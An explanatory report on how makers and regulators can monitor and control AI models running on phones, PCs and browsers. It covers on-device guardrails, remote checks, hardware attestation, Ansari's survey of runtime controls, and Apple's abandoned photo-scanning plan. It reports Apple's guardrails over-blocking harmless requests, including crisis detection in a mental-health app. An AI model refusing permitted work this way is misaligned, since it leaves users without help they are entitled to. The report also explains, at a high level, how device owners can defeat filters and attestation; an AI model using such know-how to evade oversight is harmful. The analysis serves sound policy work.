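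A duty aimed at the harm itself would do more for victims. It could require large repositories to check new uploads whose names or descriptions refer to real people, give the people depicted a quick way to demand removal, and tell one another which files they have removed. Sharing that information would help keep removed models from reappearing on other sites, as happened after Civitai's ban. Small or foreign sites might still host these models, but fewer people would find them by accident or with a simple search.

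## Models built into phones, PCs and browsers by their makers

A company that builds a model into its own product often keeps some control over it, whereas a site that hosts models loses control of a file once somebody downloads it. In 2024 Microsoft added an image generator called Cocreator to Paint, the drawing program that comes with Windows. Cocreator runs on the user's PC, but only while the user is signed in to a Microsoft account and connected to Microsoft's servers. Apple and Google have built language models into phones, computers and a browser, where they can update the models and filter the output. This control lasts only as long as people use the software as supplied, and on a PC anyone can install a different model.

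### Paint's image generator

To use Cocreator, a person types a description, such as "a cat in a garden", and starts drawing. The PC's neural processing unit, a chip designed for AI, turns the words and the sketch into a finished picture. Microsoft filters content on Azure, its cloud service. To prevent and monitor abuse, it collects the prompts and identifiers for the user and the device, but it does not store the sketches or the finished pictures. Users who repeatedly try to make harmful images can be suspended automatically, and in severe cases permanently.

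Microsoft thus keeps most of the powers of a hosted provider. It knows who the user is, can read the prompts, and can refuse a request or cut off the user. The main limitation is that an employee who later reviewed an account would see the prompts but not the pictures the PC generated. The pictures carry Content Credentials, hidden data that identifies them as AI-generated. Microsoft introduced the image generator in its Photos app with the same combination of local generation, sign-in and cloud filtering.

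The chip could make the pictures without the online check, which Microsoft chose to require. Because of the check, users lose two of the usual benefits of a local model, privacy and the ability to work offline.

### Apple's model for app developers

Apple's on-device language model has about 3 billion weights and comes with the operating system on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. App developers have been able to use it since 2025 through Apple's Foundation Models framework. Apple applies filters, which it calls guardrails, to all of the model's inputs and outputs. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error and has to decide what to tell the user. Apple tells developers that they remain responsible for their apps and suggests extra precautions, such as an allergy warning in an app that generates recipes.

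Apple also restricts use by contract. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires developers to follow Apple's acceptable use requirements and maintain "reasonable guardrails" that support them. Developers may train adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise the model, but only for purposes those requirements permit. Meta gave up such restrictions when it released Muse Glimmer under the Apache licence.

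New versions of the model arrive with operating system updates. *Apple Foundation Models in appleOS 27* (2026) quotes Apple's announcement of a family of five models, built with Google, that run partly on devices and partly on servers. In Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), engineers say that the new on-device model can interpret images and that Apple has adjusted the guardrails to block fewer harmless requests.

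Wrongly blocked requests can be dangerous. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer described an app that asks people why they want to open social media. Many of its users struggle with their mental health, so the app uses the model to judge whether someone seems to be in deep distress and shows crisis resources if they do. The guardrails often blocked the exchange, leaving the app without an answer. A companion app that must refer suicidal users to a crisis service, as California requires, would need a way to detect them that did not depend on these guardrails.

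A hosted provider could look for such failures in its logs. Apple asks developers to report them, and in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* an Apple employee invites developers to send in prompts that the guardrails wrongly refused.

Apple's usage terms let it suspend, remove or disable any of its AI features at any time without notice, and restrict people who use them abusively or illegally. Apple would have trouble using this broad legal power against one person who misused the model offline, because it would first have to find out about the misuse.

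### Gemini Nano on Android phones

Google's small model, Gemini Nano, runs on Android phones inside AICore, a system service that many apps share. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three layers of protection. Google trains the model for safety, includes safety examples when it adapts the model to a particular app, and filters both the prompt and the output before the app receives a result. AICore keeps no record of the prompt or output after it finishes a request, though the app that sent the request may keep its own copy.

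AICore has no direct access to the internet, so it downloads models through a separate open-source program. Google needs a full system update to change which other programs can connect to AICore. According to jetstream.blog, Google delivers new versions of the model by updating AICore through the Play Store, so one correction reaches every app that uses the model.

Some reporting is still possible despite this isolation. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes how features in the protected part of Android can help train a shared model. The usual technique is federated learning, in which each phone uses its own data to calculate small changes to the model and sends only those changes to a server, which combines them with changes from many other phones. Google could use a similar method to count how often its filters block something without learning who triggered them.

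### The dispute over Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google also puts Gemini Nano into Chrome on desktop computers, where it helps detect scams and write text. Websites can use it for tasks such as summarising a page. The model takes up about 4 gigabytes, and Android Authority reports that the computer needs about 20 gigabytes free to install it.

In May 2026 the privacy consultant Alexander Hanff objected to how Chrome installs the model, in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile for automated tests, in which a program opened websites and nobody touched the keyboard. Hanff found in a macOS log of file changes, which Chrome cannot edit, that Chrome had installed the weights the next day in under 15 minutes, along with smaller models for tasks such as checking text for safety. Engadget's *Chrome downloads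 a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the same file on his own computer and agreed that Chrome had not asked permission.

Hanff argued that this broke the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested. Google told Engadget that the model powers security features without sending data to the cloud, and that it uninstalls itself when the computer is short of resources. The legality may therefore depend largely on whether someone who installs a browser has also requested AI scam detection, which seems doubtful because Chrome works without it.

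The two sides also differ on what happens when a user deletes the file. Hanff wrote that Chrome downloads it again. A user had reported the same thing in a Google discussion group in October 2025, and Steiner (2025), in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*, appeared to confirm on Google's behalf that there was no way to stop it. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, updated November 2026) states that Chrome does not download the model again until a website or other software next tries to use it.

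Both accounts could be accurate. Someone who deleted the file and then visited a website that used the model would see the file return without asking for it. Google also acknowledges that in a new profile with scam detection switched on, a website can start the download just by checking whether the model is available. That may be what happened in Hanff's test.

In February 2026 Google began introducing a setting that removes the model and prevents further downloads, but in May Android Authority found that some users still did not have the setting.

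The power Hanff objected to is valuable to a safety regulator. Chrome looks for a new version of the model each time it starts, downloads it in the background and switches to it without interrupting the user. Users don't know when this has happened, as Steiner explained (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). Chrome can also delete the model while a website is using it, though it currently does so for reasons such as a full disk or an employer's policy. If Google discovered a dangerous fault, it could probably replace the model on most of these computers within days. Meta, by contrast, could only ask people to download Muse Glimmer's files again when it found a faulty template in them.

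A clear notice and a way to turn the model off permanently would address much of Hanff's objection with little loss of safety, since people who have removed the model cannot misuse it. Users also need to know which requests stay on the computer. Hanff notes that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends queries to Google's servers and does not use the local model. In a later post, That Privacy Guy alleged that Google had removed the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from its description of the on-device setting.

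| | Cocreator in Paint | Apple's built-in model | Gemini Nano on Android | Gemini Nano in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who updates it? | Microsoft | Apple, with the operating system | Google, through the Play Store | Google, automatically |
| Who filters it? | Microsoft, on its servers | Apple, on the device, and the app's developer | Google, on the device | Google, on the device, and the website |
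| Who can keep a record of prompts? | Microsoft | The app | The app | The website |
| Who can switch it off? | Microsoft, for a particular user | Apple | Google, presumably through an update | The user, an employer or Google |

### Filters, remote checks and attestation

The makers' controls use a filter on the device and a remote check. A third mechanism, attestation, can prove to someone else which software a machine is running.

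**A filter on the device** checks the prompt before the model receives it, the output before the user sees it, or both. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes such a system, built for small language models. Its first stage admits requests that match known harmless patterns, then rejects any others that match harmful patterns or that a small classifier flags as attempts to manipulate the model. For questions that need facts, the system retrieves documents before the model answers, and a final stage checks the answer against them. That stage's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when it was not given the documents, so the system's performance depends on how its filters share information as well as on how good each one is. The system also records every decision and the reason for it, which would help investigate an incident. But whoever deploys the system controls its settings,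 and the owner of a private laptop would be the one deploying it there.

In **a remote check**, the device sends the prompt or output to a server and waits for approval. The server can run a larger classifier than would fit on the device, and the company can improve it for everyone at once. The company can also compare requests from the same account over time, which is how OpenAI recognised campaigns whose individual prompts looked harmless.

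**Attestation** is proof, backed by hardware, of which software a machine is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. As the machine starts, it calculates a checksum of each piece of software before running it. To check the machine, a server sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the checksums. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer. The server verifies the signature and compares the checksums with those of approved software. If both checks pass, the server can send something the machine needs, such as a key to decrypt the model's weights.

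In principle, an owner with full control of the device can defeat the filter, the remote check and attestation. The owner can run a model without the filter. A remote check works only if the program on the device requests approval and runs the model only when approval is given. Attestation is stronger because the owner normally can't read the chip's key, but it protects only what a server withholds until it receives proof, so it doesn't stop someone who already has usable weights and works offline.

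Owners can also ignore the built-in model and install another. Apple now lets developers run other local models through its framework. An iPhone owner has less freedom than a PC owner, because Apple controls the operating system and reviews most apps. But the models that makers control most tightly are also among the least capable. Apple advises developers not to rely on its model, which has 3 billion weights, for code, arithmetic or facts. Muse Glimmer has ten times as many weights, and PC owners can run it without anyone's approval.

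A government could try to close this gap by requiring computers to run only approved AI software. Because llama.cpp is an ordinary program and a model is an ordinary file of numbers, enforcing that rule would mean preventing owners from running unapproved programs of any kind. That would be a severe restriction to impose in order to control the minority of uses that are harmful.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

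In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, asks which controls regulators could use when a model runs, rather than when a company trains it. Of the twenty mechanisms the study covers, six monitor use, seven verify that the resulting evidence is trustworthy, and seven enforce limits.

Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen, including output filters, rate limits and tracing requests to an account, have a technical basis already in commercial use. Two could be ready within two or three years, including attested inference, in which a server proves what software it used to answer. Two more, such as mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, need perhaps five to ten years of research. The last, measuring each request's energy use for regulatory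 purposes, is speculative.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Their agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small, and both judged only whether a technical basis exists, which is an easy standard to meet. Providers built rate limits largely to manage capacity and billing, and a regulator would still have to work out which limits would prevent which harms.

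Ansari then tested the mechanisms against uncooperative developers, deployers (whoever operates the model for others), users and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of capability.

- Against a user with few resources, 13 of the 20 mechanisms were adequate. This fell to 6 for a moderately capable user and 3 for one with the resources of a state.
- Against a state-level deployer, none was adequate and 17 were inadequate. Attested inference, signed records of an agent's actions, and rate limits offered partial protection.
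- Against people who fine-tune a model, safeguards inside the weights failed as the attacker's skill increased. Controls outside the model, such as a provider's separate filter or its power to suspend an account, could survive.

These ratings don't cover local use. Ansari took the evidence from commercial providers and treated models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage, because no shared system could monitor a model on an offline home computer. The suggested fallback is to control the hardware, but American chip rules are based on a measure that poorly predicts how well a computer runs a model for one person.

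The gap is larger than the state-level category suggests. Most of the mechanisms fail against a state because it runs the model on its own machines, where no provider can log, filter or limit its use. A student with a gaming graphics card can do the same with Muse Glimmer, though not with the largest models or for millions of people. A rating based on where the model runs would describe this risk better than one based on the user's wealth or skill.

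### Apple's plan to scan photos

A device could also report what its owner does. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse on iPhones as people uploaded photos to iCloud. The plan did not involve generative AI, but it is the best-known test of whether people will accept a phone that may report them.

Under Apple's plan, the phone would have calculated a fingerprint of each photo and compared it with fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike a checksum, the fingerprint was designed to stay the same if someone resized the image or changed its colours. The phone could not have determined whether a photo matched, but would have attached an encrypted voucher to each upload. Apple could have opened the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Apple employees would then have checked the images before reporting the account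 to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The threshold relied on a mathematical method called secret sharing. Just as two points determine a straight line, 30 points determine a polynomial curve of degree 29. Each matching photo would have given Apple one point on this curve, and the key to the vouchers was the place where the curve crossed the vertical axis. With only 29 points, every possible key would have remained equally likely.

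The threshold would also have protected people from accidental matches. If one innocent photo in a million matched by mistake, a library of 20,000 photos would have about a 2% chance of containing a false match, but thirty independent mistakes in one library would practically never happen. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

Critics objected more to the precedent than to the error rate. Users could not inspect the list of fingerprints, and a government might force Apple to add political images to it. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. Researchers soon produced different images with the same fingerprint, which raised the possibility of deliberate false matches. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned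 it in December 2022. It later warned, as critics had, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Reporting AI prompts would be harder to defend. There is no list of known bad prompts to match, so a classifier would have to judge new text. If 100 million people each sent 10 prompts a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise a million false alarms daily. A threshold would help much less than it did for photos, because the errors would not be independent. A crime novelist or a nurse could trigger the classifier repeatedly for innocent reasons.

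Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries resembles communications surveillance more than financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement.

Cocreator is more intrusive than Apple's scanning plan in one respect, because Microsoft receives prompts from everyone who uses it, whereas Apple would have seen nothing from accounts below the threshold. But Cocreator is one optional tool with a stated condition, while Apple's plan covered people's own photographs. The guardrails that Apple and Google now use on devices avoid the objection because they block content without reporting anyone, so they also don't alert the police, regulators or the companies themselves to a persistent attacker.

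### Cloud services that the provider cannot read

Some requests are too difficult for a phone, so Apple sends them to a service called Private Cloud Compute. In June, Apple let app developers use the larger model that runs there (Apple, 2026). That model can work with about 32,000 tokens at once, compared with 4,000 to 8,000 for the one on the device, and it can reason at length before answering. Apple promises never to store users' data and to use it only to answer the request.

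The service reverses the attestation in the earlier example, so the server proves to the phone what software it is running. Before sending a request, the phone checks that Apple has listed that software in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only a server running listed software can read it. The software has no tools that would let Apple's staff look at requests, and Apple publishes it so that outside researchers can check this. Google and Meta announced similar services in 2025. Ansari found that none of the four providers studied offered attested inference through its ordinary service for developers. The study did not cover Apple, which has used attested inference for its own features since 2024.

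Apple operates Private Cloud Compute but can see almost as little of the content of requests as Meta can with Muse Glimmer.

| Duty | Ordinary hosted service | Private Cloud Compute | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The provider can read prompts and outputs | Apple can count requests but not read them | The developer sees nothing |
| Enforcing a usage policy | The provider can filter requests, investigate users and close accounts | Apple can filter automatically and limit accounts, but has little evidence with which to investigate | The developer has only written terms |
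| Reporting incidents | The provider can search its logs | Apple depends on users and victims | The developer depends on users and victims |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | The provider can do this at once | Apple can do this at once | Existing copies keep working |

Apple counts requests against each user's iCloud account to apply a daily limit. Its usage terms also let it consider the volume, frequency and complexity of requests when deciding whether someone's use is unreasonable. Checking usage this way might reveal a person running thousands of automated requests. It would not have exposed the Russian operators who had ChatGPT write their reports, because OpenAI recognised that campaign from what the operators wrote.

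A law that applied monitoring duties to every hosted service would therefore either ban this design or require something the company can't do. A ban would harm people with good reasons for secrecy, such as patients and lawyers, and could push some of them to local models, which nobody can withdraw. A regulator could instead accept the lack of logs for weaker models and expect stronger testing and automatic filters in return.

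A provider could also run a classifier on the protected server that releases a request for human review only when it is nearly certain that the request concerns, say, a biological weapon. The main objection to Apple's photo plan would apply here too, since a government could press the provider to flag more kinds of request. But researchers can inspect the server's software, so they would be more likely to notice a change than iPhone users would have been with Apple's secret list of image fingerprints.
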